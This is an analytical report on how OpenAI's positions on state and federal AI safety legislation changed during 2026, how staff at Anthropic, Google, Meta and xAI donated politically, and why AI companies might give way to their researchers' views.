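The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed later in July, fell outside California's disclosure rules, so SB 53 had not obliged the company to report it. On August 21 OpenAI asked the state to close that gap. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, lists what it wanted:

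- The law should cover models that are still in training or evaluation.
- Developers should monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.
- Cybersecurity protections should be stronger throughout development.

No other major lab had asked for changes to the law. The definition of an incident reads like a description of what had just happened at Hugging Face, and it leaves out many other kinds of failure.

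On September 9 Lehane dropped much of July's caution about the states. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), he endorsed four California bills and wrote that states should "raise the bar" until Congress acts. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not backed some of these bills before and was "reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities". Among the four, SB 1119 protects children who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards.

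The other two concern audits. SB 813 lets California designate independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws regulate the auditors, whereas Illinois requires developers to hire one. Lehane still preferred that Congress require technical assessments, but he now thought California could help establish the system in the meantime.

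OpenAI's support came too late to affect either vote, although Curi described it as coming "at the 11th hour". The legislature had approved SB 813 by August 31, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026), and Newsom signed both audit bills on the day of Lehane's post (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

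### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It came out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, whose preemption language could have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Lehane praised the two representatives' proposals and the three state laws in the same July post. Those positions are consistent if the state laws are only temporary steps toward a federal one. Employees who were pleased about SB 315 may be less happy with that approach.

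On September 15 OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's independent audit requirement, but not the whole bill. An auditor would have to judge whether a developer's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This is a stricter test than Illinois's, which holds a company only to its own promises. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called the endorsement the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind. Lehane had already included independent audits in a July list of what federal law should contain, so the change in September was that OpenAI supported them in a specific bill.

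*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that many Democrats regarded the FRONTIER Act as a nonstarter in October because it would preempt state laws. Transformer reported that by December, Trahan had a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place.

OpenAI also reportedly came to support tighter controls on chip exports after some initial reluctance. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China* cites a November 12 Bloomberg report that the company had privately told lawmakers of its support. Anthropic had publicly supported all three of the bills under discussion.

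Lehane's agenda for the 2028 presidential election, published on November 4, includes enforceable safety standards and ways to shut down dangerous systems. Jolyen (2026) noted in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* that OpenAI had opposed a bill with shutdown requirements in 2024.

### The dates side by side

| 2026 | OpenAI's position | Staff action | Outside events |
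|---|---|---|---|
| April | Backs the SB 3444 liability shield | Employees express disappointment in the following weeks | Anthropic and law professors attack the bill |
| May 13 | Endorses SB 315 | Employees confront Lehane at some point in May | SB 315 is two weeks from a unanimous House vote |
| July 15 | Warns states against "policy creep" | Employees announce gifts to Guardrails Alliance | Illinois has just enacted SB 315 |
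| August 21 | Asks California to toughen SB 53 | 330 employees have signed "Pacing the Frontier" | OpenAI has disclosed the Hugging Face breach |
| September 9 | Backs four California bills | Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic the day before | All four bills have passed the legislature |
| September 15 | Backs audits in the FRONTIER Act | A new cross-company staff coalition is forming | Amodei and Altman have called for slower development |
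| November 12 | Reportedly backs chip controls | A member of the safety team quit in October | Democrats have won both houses of Congress |

From July onwards, staff action and outside events came so close together that the order of dates can't separate their effects. The dates do rule out a few explanations. Coxon's resignation did not produce the September endorsements, because OpenAI could not have reviewed four bills overnight and had already written to Newsom on August 28 to support SB 1119 (OpenAI 2026). The Hugging Face breach cannot explain the switch in Illinois, which happened two months earlier.

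The petition is also a poor match for what followed, since it contained no request about SB 53 or auditors.

### Three accounts of the change

Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had "helped push" OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The switch in Illinois fits this modest claim. They are judging their own campaign, but a source close to the Trump administration also attributed the change to staff, complaining to Curi that researchers had "neutered" the company and that it was no longer leading on policy. That source probably dislikes OpenAI's new position, and blaming the staff is an easy way to explain it. A White House official, however, told her that the company had been an incredible partner.

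OpenAI has a different explanation. A spokesperson told Curi that there was plenty of internal debate, but that "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology". This fits August and September well. OpenAI had said that Astra, a model it was preparing, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and it had paused some internal work until it had stronger security. Companies don't usually pause work on their best model for publicity, which suggests the concern was sincere. The explanation fits May poorly, because the reasons OpenAI gave then for backing SB 315 were about consistent laws, not a jump in capabilities.

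The company's account is also harder to separate from the staff's than it looks, because researchers are the ones who see what the models can do. In the September post, Lehane gave three reasons for urgency: Astra's capabilities, early signs that AI was speeding up research, and an essay by Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki is an executive, but he had also signed the July petition alongside hundreds of his researchers. If people like him persuaded Lehane by describing their results, both accounts are true. The remaining disagreement is over whether staff changed the policy by informing executives or by pressuring them, and public statements won't settle it.

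People close to the companies gave Curi a third account, in which executives responded to a political backlash by trying to shape regulation they saw as partly inevitable, instead of simply resisting it. OpenAI's timing supports this. It welcomed SB 53 after it was signed, endorsed SB 315 when the bill was close to passing, and backed the California audit bills when they awaited only the governor's decision. It came to support chip controls while lawmakers were trying to attach them to the annual defence bill. The two clearest exceptions are its request to amend SB 53 and its support for independent audits in a Massachusetts bill that was still under consideration.

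Executives also had commercial reasons to adapt. OpenAI filed for its IPO in early June, according to a headline in Fortune, which also reported a multistate investigation into possible harm to users. PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes thought that calls for caution helped the big labs look like safe investments and kept smaller rivals out (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez something similar about the August request. He said OpenAI had already paid for the safeguards it wanted California to require, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and competitors would now have to pay too. He added that the protections might still be necessary.

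The share sale is a weaker argument than it first seems. Reuters noted that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits by slowing the release of new models, so investors may not welcome a company's call for them. Anthropic, which also called for federal rules while preparing to list, had asked for regulation for years before its offering.

Adaptation doesn't explain everything, because a company that expects a bill to pass doesn't have to endorse it. With SB 53 in 2025, OpenAI asked for an exemption, lost, and issued a friendly statement without endorsing the bill. In 2026, when SB 315 was also heading for passage, OpenAI endorsed it by name before the final vote. By then the public mood had changed, among other things, and staff were complaining directly to Lehane's team. Staff pressure is a reasonable explanation for why OpenAI went as far as an endorsement, but a much less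 convincing one for why it accepted state regulation at all.

### Groups without researchers of their own

Leading the Future also softened its message in the same months, though it has no research staff who could pressure it by resigning. In 2025, Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws, so their 2026 endorsements of SB 315 and the RAISE Act were a real change.

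OpenAI's new position may have spread to the super PAC through Greg Brockman or Lehane, in which case OpenAI's staff may have changed the position of a group they were trying to defeat. Or both organisations may have been reacting to the same hostile voters and popular state laws, and would have changed their positions without any staff campaign.

Andreessen Horowitz, the other big funder of Leading the Future, also backs the American Innovators Network, which opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. The two groups faced the same political climate, but only Leading the Future, which had a donor from OpenAI, softened its position. This is weak evidence of influence from OpenAI, because Leading the Future also had to win elections in 2026 and so had more reason than a lobbying group to avoid looking hostile to popular laws.

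The groups also gave up little by softening their position. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 only after the legislature had passed it, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act months after Hochul had signed it. Leading the Future continued to support candidates such as Andy Barr, the Republican running for the Senate in Kentucky, who wanted Congress to block state AI rules. OpenAI went further when it asked California to extend its obligations.

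The Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill to protect young social media users, is another test of whether staff pressure mattered. OpenAI endorsed it on the same day it endorsed SB 315. Engadget's *OpenAI endorses the Kids Online Safety Act* reports that Apple, Microsoft, Snap and X have also endorsed the bill at various times. The known staff complaints at OpenAI in those weeks were about the super PAC and the company's AI policy work, and OpenAI was facing lawsuits over its safety record. Evidently, lawsuits and the wish to look responsible can lead a company to endorse a bill without a revolt by researchers. However, the bill is mainly about social media, so it required less of OpenAI than SB 315 did.

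By November even Meta sounded more cautious, though far fewer of its staff than OpenAI's had signed the July petition. Alexandr Wang, a senior AI executive at Meta, warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, instead complained of excessive alarm, but Nvidia sells chips to all the labs and would lose business if they slowed down. These cases suggest that the general drift towards caution did not depend on staff. They are weaker evidence on whether OpenAI would have moved as early or as far without staff pressure.

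### What evidence would separate the explanations

Internal records from April and May 2026 would be the most useful evidence. If Lehane's team decided to drop SB 3444 before employees complained, the best case for staff influence fails. If the team was still defending the bill in internal meetings and then gave way, that case becomes strong. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had developed models without necessary safeguards, and cited the Hugging Face attack. The lawsuit may bring out documents about the summer, but probably fewer about Illinois.

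Future bills could provide a clearer test of staff influence, especially a bill that staff want but that is likely to fail, because an executive who is only adapting to expected laws has no reason to support it. The next Congress may well produce such bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to pass most laws. President Trump also opposes broad restrictions on AI. If OpenAI campaigned for a strict federal bill without preemption under those conditions, the theory that it only backs bills it expects to pass would be much less plausible.

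If capabilities drive OpenAI's positions, as the company says, those positions should also get stricter as its models improve, even when public attention moves elsewhere. Pachocki's proposal of November 22 fits that prediction. He asked developers to agree not to train models beyond a common capability limit until they can monitor them better, and Altman endorsed the proposal, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be, so it is impossible to tell yet whether the proposal would require OpenAI to give anything up.

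If employees stop speaking up, OpenAI's later position on regulation would also help show how much their pressure mattered. One of the three employees OpenAI fired in October said they had been fired for putting safety first. If the dismissals discourage others from speaking up and OpenAI still supports stricter laws in 2027, staff pressure probably had less effect than employees believed. A return to asking for exemptions once the complaints stop would mean the pressure mattered more than the company admitted.

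## Do staff and company agree at Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers?

*OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) describes workers and executives at Anthropic as "walking in lockstep" on AI politics. They mostly want the same policies, but they donate to quite different people. Staff and company are further apart at Google and Meta.

| Developer | Company money | Staff giving on AI, 2026 elections | Main difference |
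|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None declared | About $640,000, for stricter rules | The president and his wife gave $25 million to the other side |
| Anthropic | $40 million to a nonprofit, with elections excluded, and a company PAC | About $3.8 million, for stricter rules | Which candidates and which party |
| Google | A company PAC | About $520,000, mostly for stricter rules | SB 1047 in 2024 |
| Meta | $65 million for state elections, $25 million of it later refunded, and a company PAC | About $88,000, mostly to Democrats | The company spends against strict state laws |

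The staff totals come from different dates in 2026, so they are only good for rough comparisons.

### AnthroPAC

AnthroPAC had raised $403,937 by mid-October 2026 and given $198,250 to candidates, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026). Of that, $104,000 went to 43 Republicans and $94,250 to 38 Democrats, typically $2,500 each. It also gave $123,500 to party committees and to PACs run by politicians or their allies, including $15,000 to each of the four committees that run the parties' House and Senate campaigns.

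The recipients are mostly sitting members of Congress, and many hold posts that matter to an AI company. Brett Guthrie chairs the House committee that handles most technology law, and Brian Mast chairs the one that oversees export controls on chips. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, got $3,500. Gifts this small help a company get lawmakers to listen to it, though they rarely change an election.

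Alex Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the state legislators whom staff favoured, got nothing from AnthroPAC. Anthropic employees gave about $202,000 to Wiener's campaign, slightly more than the PAC gave to all 81 of its candidates. The seven candidates on Transformer's page for Anthropic staff are all Democrats, and none is on AnthroPAC's list. Some staff did support Republicans through a super PAC. Jan Leike, the alignment researcher, gave $100,000 each to Public First's Democratic and Republican super PACs, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) found a few Anthropic and Adobe employees among the donors to the Republican one.

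In October, Transformer listed 51 people at Anthropic who had given AnthroPAC the $5,000 maximum, including co-founders Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish. Their donations made up about 70% of the staff money Transformer had traced to the PAC. At least 24 of the 51 had also given to Bores, Wiener or Rutinel. Other employees were giving about $416 at a time, probably through payroll deductions, since twelve such payments would come to almost exactly $5,000.

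Some donors therefore helped to pay for gifts they might not have chosen. Leike gave the PAC $5,000, and the PAC gave $2,500 to Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom Guardrails Alliance was trying to defeat. Leike may not have objected, since a donor can want the author of a law they favor to be in Congress and also want the company's lobbyists to have access to as many offices as possible.

Anthropic had particular reason to want Republican allies. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Gold reported. Anthropic is now also preparing for the next presidential race, with a programme to explain AI, and the case for governing it, to serious candidates in both parties (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*).

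A company spokesperson told Transformer that employees "make their own political donations as private citizens". The giving patterns fit that statement, since a company directing its employees' donations would be unlikely to concentrate them on a few Democrats while its own PAC tried to look bipartisan.

### The company's $40 million and Amodei's $1 million

Anthropic's $40 million may not be used in federal, state or local elections, according to the statement it published with its second $20 million gift on July 21. Its spokesperson had mentioned only federal elections when telling Transformer in April about the first gift, made in February.

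The difference matters for the Tennessee governor's race. On the day of the first gift, Public First Action announced an advertising campaign supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican candidate for governor, according to Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. Anthropic's money could not have paid for advertisements meant to elect her under the terms stated in July, but it could have under the terms described in April, since a governor's race isn't federal. The July wording may simply be the fuller description of an agreement that never changed. Outsiders can't tell which donor paid for which advertisement, because the group doesn't have to disclose it.

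Restricted money can still help with elections indirectly. Because a 501(c)(4) is usually expected to keep election work below half of its spending, $40 million spent on education lets Public First Action spend almost as much of other donors' money on elections, and those donors don't have to pay for the education work. Anthropic did restrict its gift, but it stayed out of the midterms only in a narrow sense.

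Anthropic also calls for stricter rules than the state laws its staff have been defending. One of its engineers gave $7,000 to Wiener, who wrote the California law. But the company argued in its July statement that transparency, the core of the California and New York laws, "alone is insufficient". It wants governments to check companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules and be able to slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe.

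Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which could spend it directly on elections. The super PAC transferred $3.3 million during the second quarter and ended June with about $494,000, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Amodei's gift resembles Greg Brockman's in that both are personal donations by people who help set their company's policy. NDTV Profit described Public First as "funded by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei" and other safety advocates, although he gave less than a third of the money that one of its super PACs raised in one quarter. But Peter Lofgren, an Anthropic employee, gave almost exactly as much as Amodei, while the Brockmans gave far more than all the OpenAI staff combined. An Anthropic employee who disliked Amodei's donation could match or outspend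 it with a few colleagues, but nobody at OpenAI could have done the same with the Brockmans' donation.

### Ziegler and Dream NYC

The largest independent effort by an Anthropic employee was Daniel Ziegler's support for Dream NYC, the super PAC that backed Bores. Transformer first described Ziegler as the group's creator, but corrected this on June 1 to say that he was its first donor and, initially, its only one.

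Other donors joined Ziegler in 2026. By the end of March the group had raised $402,510, according to Transformer's *Dream NYC* (2026). Ziegler had given $290,000, a donor at the trading firm Jane Street $100,000 and a third person $12,500. In a June filing, Dream NYC (2026) reported receiving $801,500 between April 1 and June 3, about twice what it had raised before then.

Most of the money seems to have gone to ordinary campaigning. In a notice filed on June 11, Dream NYC reported spending $55,034 on mailers, which brought its total for the race to $1.67 million. By the primary twelve days later, the total was about $2.48 million, so the group spent roughly a third of its money in the last two weeks.

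Like the company's other large donors, Ziegler could pay for a leaflet telling Manhattan voters to choose Bores, which Anthropic could not do with its $40 million. Anthropic benefited if Bores won, but the public record doesn't show the company steering the group. Ziegler also supported several other candidates in the same cause, which suggests he didn't need the company's direction.

### Disagreement inside Anthropic

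Little has been documented about Anthropic staff disputing the company's position on a particular law. The best example is a mild disagreement, in which the Anthropic employees who signed the 2024 statement for SB 1047 backed the bill without the reservations that Amodei, their chief executive, had expressed the month before.

The comments on the July 2026 petition showed a wider range of views, and Jacob Coxon's resignation in September was a serious break with the company, but neither was a dispute over a bill.

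This thin record may make Anthropic look more united than it is. OpenAI staff leaked their messages partly to pressure executives who disagreed with them. Staff have much less to gain from leaking when they lose an argument about the details of a federal bill to executives who mostly share their aims.

Anthropic's co-founders and staff differ more visibly over which party they support. Shultz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* that Brown, who is also the chief compute officer, gave $250,000 in 2026 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. He also gave $5,300 to Blackburn and apparently $25,000 to a group that recruits Republican candidates for local offices in Texas. Shultz noted that Brown's few earlier donations had not gone to Republicans, and linked the change to Anthropic's attempts to improve relations with the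 Trump administration.

Brown's colleagues, meanwhile, gave about $92,000 to two Democrats competing for a Senate seat in Michigan. The co-founder and the company's engineers helped different parties' Senate campaigns, but they don't necessarily disagree about AI law. Brown is responsible for getting the company enough computing power, and Blackburn has said that data centres will be an important part of Tennessee's growth. Public First Action promoted Blackburn for wanting to rein in the AI industry.

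Blackburn also received money from other Anthropic executives and employees, some of whom Shultz describes as "ostensibly liberal". Those donations arrived in a single week in late June, which Shultz took as a sign of a coordinated effort or a fundraiser. Of the staff donations on record, these come closest to matching the company's political outreach.

The FEC's records don't include gifts to candidates for governor, so Shultz found these by searching state databases. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reports similar donations while the state's legislature was weighing new AI safety rules.

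### Google, Microsoft and xAI

Google's staff and executives seem at first to be on opposite sides. By June 2026, people who named Google as their employer had given $274,451 to candidates in races where AI money was being spent, according to Transformer. About $196,000 of that went to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel, nearly all from engineers and researchers. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind then gave Public First $250,000, which almost doubled the total.

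Six senior people gave to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska. They included Kent Walker, who runs Google's global affairs, and Karan Bhatia, its vice president for government affairs. Five gave $3,500 each and the sixth gave $1,000.

The Google executives' gifts to Senator Ricketts are poor evidence that management opposes what the engineers want. Public First's Republican super PAC also advertised for him, because he wants to keep advanced AI chips away from China. The executives may have given for that reason, for another, or just to get to know a senator who was likely to be re-elected. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, gave $3,500 to Mallory McMorrow in Michigan, one of the candidates Anthropic staff supported.

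The PAC of Google's parent, Alphabet, gives to both parties. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that Google gave $1 million to President Trump's inauguration while asking for exemptions that would let it train AI on copyrighted material. The clearest disagreement between Google and its staff over a safety bill remains the one over SB 1047, which the company opposed and 19 people at Google DeepMind supported. Google's larger staff protests have been about military work.

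Microsoft also has a bipartisan company PAC, the Los Angeles Times reported, but there is little evidence of its staff taking part in this dispute. Of the 1,134 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day, at most 18 came from Microsoft, xAI and all other companies combined, and the rest came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. The organisers may have known fewer people at the other companies, so the number doesn't show what their staff believe.

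xAI acts politically through Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit, about four times what both AI networks spent. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reported that Musk had given at least $276 million since July to help Republicans, much of it to a super PAC supporting Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race. Because this money supported a party, its effect on AI regulation depends on what that party's members do.

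xAI had not opposed SB 1047, so Rob Keele, its head of legal, was not going against the company when he signed the statement supporting the bill. If any employees of X, the social network that merged with xAI in 2025, gave to Public First Action, they would have had good reason to prefer a group that doesn't name its donors.

### Meta

Meta is the main company spending its own money against strict AI rules, and it does so at the state level. In 2025, it gave a total of $65 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, which can operate in several states, and to a committee for California, according to Freeman (2026), *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*. State races suit Meta because many states allow corporate donations to candidates, which federal law forbids.

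Brian Rice, Meta's vice president for public policy, said the aim was to counter a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations", Quartz's *Meta's next political bet on AI will be at the state level* (2025) reported. A Republican strategist and a Democratic consulting firm ran the larger group. Meta later added two committees, Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* reported that the first money went to Republicans in Texas, where Meta is building three data centres, and to at least four legislative races in Illinois.

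Illinois passed its audit law despite Meta's spending. This is weak evidence about whether the spending works, because candidates elected in November 2026 won't take their seats until January. In California, Meta's committee spent about $1.2 million to support Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor, according to The Daily Beast. Most of Meta's summer refunds came from the larger group, which returned $22 million in July and August. The California committee returned $3 million.

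Meta also has an ordinary company PAC for federal candidates, which it set up in 2011. Meta states on its political engagement page that the "personal political preferences" of its executives, directors and employees don't influence what the PAC or the company gives, though the page lists employees' interests as one consideration. The PAC depends on voluntary donations from employees, so those who give are funding the company's political choices.

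Meta staff have donated little over AI, and the published total overstates the amount. Transformer's tracker page *Meta* shows $201,742 from Meta employees, but $100,000 of that came from one researcher, Todor Markov, whom the tracker's Anthropic page lists as Anthropic staff. Another $14,000 came from someone listed as a Meta intern who also appears on the Anthropic page. They may have changed jobs, or the filings may name an old employer. Without those two donors, the total is about $88,000. More than a third of that went to Abdul El-Sayed, the Michigan Democrat, in 107 gifts averaging $290. Many of those donors would have liked his politics for reasons unrelated to AI.

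Meta's staff were already politically distant from its management. They gave $4.7 million in the 2024 elections, 80% of it to Democrats, whereas the company gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration (Bloomberg, 2024). This partisan gap hasn't turned into an open fight over AI laws like the one at OpenAI. The few public signs of dissent are that three employees signed the statement supporting SB 1047, against the company's position, and 62 signed the July petition along with Meta's chief scientist.

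### Where are the staff who oppose regulation?

Some employees of these companies surely think the state laws are a mistake, but they are very hard to find in the records. Leading the Future's federal super PAC had four donors in 2025, and none was an employee below executive level. Transformer's staff pages for Anthropic, Google and Meta show no gifts to the PAC.

The nearest example is two people at Google who gave a total of $750 to candidates whom Leading the Future supported. One gave $500 to Jessica Steinmann in Texas, and the other gave $250 to Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Both candidates are Republicans, so the donors may have been thinking about taxes or immigration rather than AI.

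Public statements are a little easier to find, but they come from senior people. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against SB 1047 in 2024. The sceptical staff remarks attached to the July petition came from people who had signed it. There is no well-known letter in which lab employees ask a governor to veto a safety bill.

Part of the explanation is that the records are incomplete. Build American AI doesn't name its donors, so an engineer could have given it $50,000 without appearing in the records. The tracker also follows only a chosen set of committees with known ties to AI, according to Transformer, so Tom Brown's $250,000 isn't on its Anthropic page. It would also miss an engineer who dislikes regulation in general and gives to an ordinary Republican campaign, but it counts one who is worried about the risks of AI and gives to Bores.

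Staff who favour light rules may also feel less need to act. Meta's engineers don't have to organise against state AI laws when Meta has already put $65 million into state politics. Someone who thinks an audit requirement wastes money has a weaker motive than someone who thinks people could die without it. Speaking up is probably also harder for opponents of regulation, who may share an office with people who signed the petition. And reporters are more interested in staff who contradict their employer than in staff who agree.

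The idea that employees leave political giving to their employer doesn't explain everything, however. Anthropic staff were giving heavily to campaigns in early 2026, when most of the press believed the company's money would pay for election advertising. Unless they knew about the restriction on that money, they gave even though they thought their employer was paying. If a comparable number of people at OpenAI, Google or Meta had felt as strongly in the other direction, a few of them would probably have donated to Leading the Future.

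## Why would a company give way to its researchers' politics?

Executives decide which bills an AI company supports, and they do not have to consult the research staff. Researchers can still influence the decision because executives depend on them. Researchers can leave for a rival, and the people a company hopes to hire can choose to work for one instead. Executives also need their staff's trust, and lobbyists need lawmakers to believe that the company's experts support its position. Employees can also stop giving to the company PAC, and political scientists have mostly studied this kind of influence because federal filings make it easy to measure.

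### Leaving for a rival

The best AI researchers are in very short supply. During the hiring battles of 2025, the most sought-after received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, as Fried and Mills (2026) reported in *AI's rebellion phase*, an Axios newsletter. An executive who thinks the staff are wrong about regulation may still give way rather than risk having to replace them at those prices.

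Suppose fifty researchers dislike a company's position on a bill, and each becomes 4 percentage points more likely to leave within a year. The company should expect to lose two more people. If each departure costs $20 million in pay for a replacement and delayed work, the position has an expected cost of $40 million, more than the $25 million that Greg Brockman decided not to give Leading the Future. The staffing and cost figures are invented, but the example shows how staff can make a policy expensive even if nobody resigns. The cost depends on who objects, since the company could ignore the same fifty people if it could replace them in a month at ordinary salaries.

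Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, gave an early account of this bargaining power using five factors from labour research: what the employer sells, how bargaining is organised, the technology of production, the state of the economy, and how committed employees are to acting together. Belfield judged that AI researchers had "substantial bargaining power" but that it could change. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) builds on this work and stresses that AI workers share a coherent culture, which makes it easier for them to organise. Both works use cases such as the Google protest over Project Maven to explain why staff might win, but neither measures how often they do.

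The threat to leave also works only if the objectors have somewhere better to go. An OpenAI researcher who wants stricter rules can apply to Anthropic, and OpenAI staff made that point to management. An Anthropic researcher who thinks Anthropic is too lax has no stricter rival of similar size to join. If OpenAI's positions keep moving closer to Anthropic's, OpenAI's staff will lose some of this leverage, because changing employers would make less political difference.

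Unvested shares make leaving expensive. Jacob Coxon gave up all his Anthropic equity by quitting two months early, and few people would do the same over a clause in a state bill. But Fried and Mills list favourable vesting schedules among the perks of top researchers, so the people a company most wants to keep may also be the most able to afford to leave. A stock market listing could make leaving easier for staff who can sell their vested shares, but harder for colleagues still waiting for theirs, who could see exactly what they would lose.

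AI may weaken the threat. If companies soon automate AI research, as the "Pacing the Frontier" petition warned, they will need fewer researchers, and staff could lose their leverage when they most want to use it. For a while, though, their leverage could grow, because a researcher who directs hundreds of AI agents might be harder to replace than one who writes code alone.

### Do people leave over politics?

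The most detailed evidence comes from finance. Sekou Bermiss and Rory McDonald followed more than 40,000 investment professionals in US private equity over ten years, according to Texas McCombs' *Political Misfits in the Workplace*. They used campaign donations to estimate how liberal or conservative each person was compared with others at the firm, then looked at who left. They expected people to leave sooner if they were either more liberal or more conservative than their colleagues.

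Only conservatives at liberal firms were more likely to leave than the average employee. Liberals at conservative firms were less likely to leave, even though both groups described feeling marginalised in interviews with the researchers. Writing for LSE Business Review, Bermiss suggested that some misfits are "tempered radicals", who stay and press for modest changes, and that others see an office full of opponents as the best place to change minds.

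A second study, the published version of *Do CEOs affect employees' political choices?* (Fedaseyeu and two co-authors, 2020), points the other way on average. It found that employees were more likely to leave if their donations did not align with their chief executive's. Both results can be true, since an average across all mismatched employees can hide a difference between conservatives and liberals.

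OpenAI's dissenters look more like the liberal misfits. They gave almost entirely to Democrats, and many stayed at the company while funding the other side. If Bermiss and McDonald's pattern holds for them, executives have less reason to worry about a mass departure than about years of argument in the office. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff recommends roughly that kind of long internal argument to people who stay.

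Private equity is an imperfect comparison, though, because the study measured general left-right politics. An employee can disagree with an employer about audits of AI models while agreeing with it about almost everything else.

Investors seem to think that losing a dissenter can hurt a company. *The Political Polarization of Corporate America* used voter registration records for top executives at US companies in the S&P 1500 from 2008 to 2020. Share prices fell when companies announced the departure of an executive whose party differed from that of the other executives. The result may not hold for researchers, but it is evidence against the idea that companies benefit when dissenters leave.

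### Choosing where to work

A company can also lose potential recruits over its political positions, though this is hard to document because candidates rarely say publicly which offers they turned down or why.

A company's politics can affect a candidate's choice only if the candidate knows about them and has another offer that is about as good. Bermiss told Texas McCombs that most people would take a good job even if they expected to fit in badly. That is probably true of a junior engineer with one offer. But an elite researcher may have several offers with similar pay and computing power, and the company president's $25 million gift could easily decide between them. The gift was hard to miss, since newspapers had covered it for months.

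Recruitment pressure may fade, however, because a company that ignores it will end up with staff who object less. *The Political Polarization of Corporate America* found that top executives at US companies increasingly work with members of their own party, partly because of who leaves and who replaces them. If AI researchers sorted themselves the same way, supporters of strict rules would gather at Anthropic, leaving few at other companies to complain. That has not happened much yet, since the recorded AI donations from staff at OpenAI and Google went mostly to the same side as those from Anthropic staff.

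### Staff who stop trusting their leaders

Fried and Mills point out that many frontier developers began as idealistic research labs that valued openness. Their executives still ask staff to keep secrets, work very hard and believe that the company will handle a dangerous technology responsibly. Employees who lose that belief can do a lot of damage without resigning, for example by leaking messages or refusing to help with a launch.

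Adam Wowak, John Busenbark and Donald Hambrick tested what happens to employees' commitment when a chief executive takes a political side. In 2016 North Carolina passed a law that, among other things, restricted which public toilets transgender people could use, and nearly 100 chief executives signed a letter against it. The researchers compared 74 companies whose chief executive signed with 251 whose chief executive declined an invitation to sign, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Study examines bathroom bill to reveal implications of CEO sociopolitical activism*.

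The study measured employees' commitment by the change in each company's rating on Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers. Ratings rose at companies where the staff were mostly liberal and so tended to agree with the letter, and fell where the staff disagreed with it. Donations to Democrats followed the same pattern. Executives chose whether to sign, so the companies whose executives signed may have differed in other ways from those whose executives did not. Glassdoor reviewers are also a self-selected minority of employees.

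On this evidence, Brockman should have expected trouble when he took a public side that many of OpenAI's politically active staff opposed.

Low morale only changes policy if it threatens the executives, though. *Do Boards Reward and Punish CEOs Based on Employee Satisfaction Ratings?* (Abdulsalam and colleagues, 2024) found that chief executives tend to get larger bonuses when Glassdoor ratings rise, and that boards dismiss them more often when employees become less satisfied. Bad management could explain part of this by causing both the dissatisfaction and the dismissal. This pressure hardly exists at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and no board can remove him against his will.

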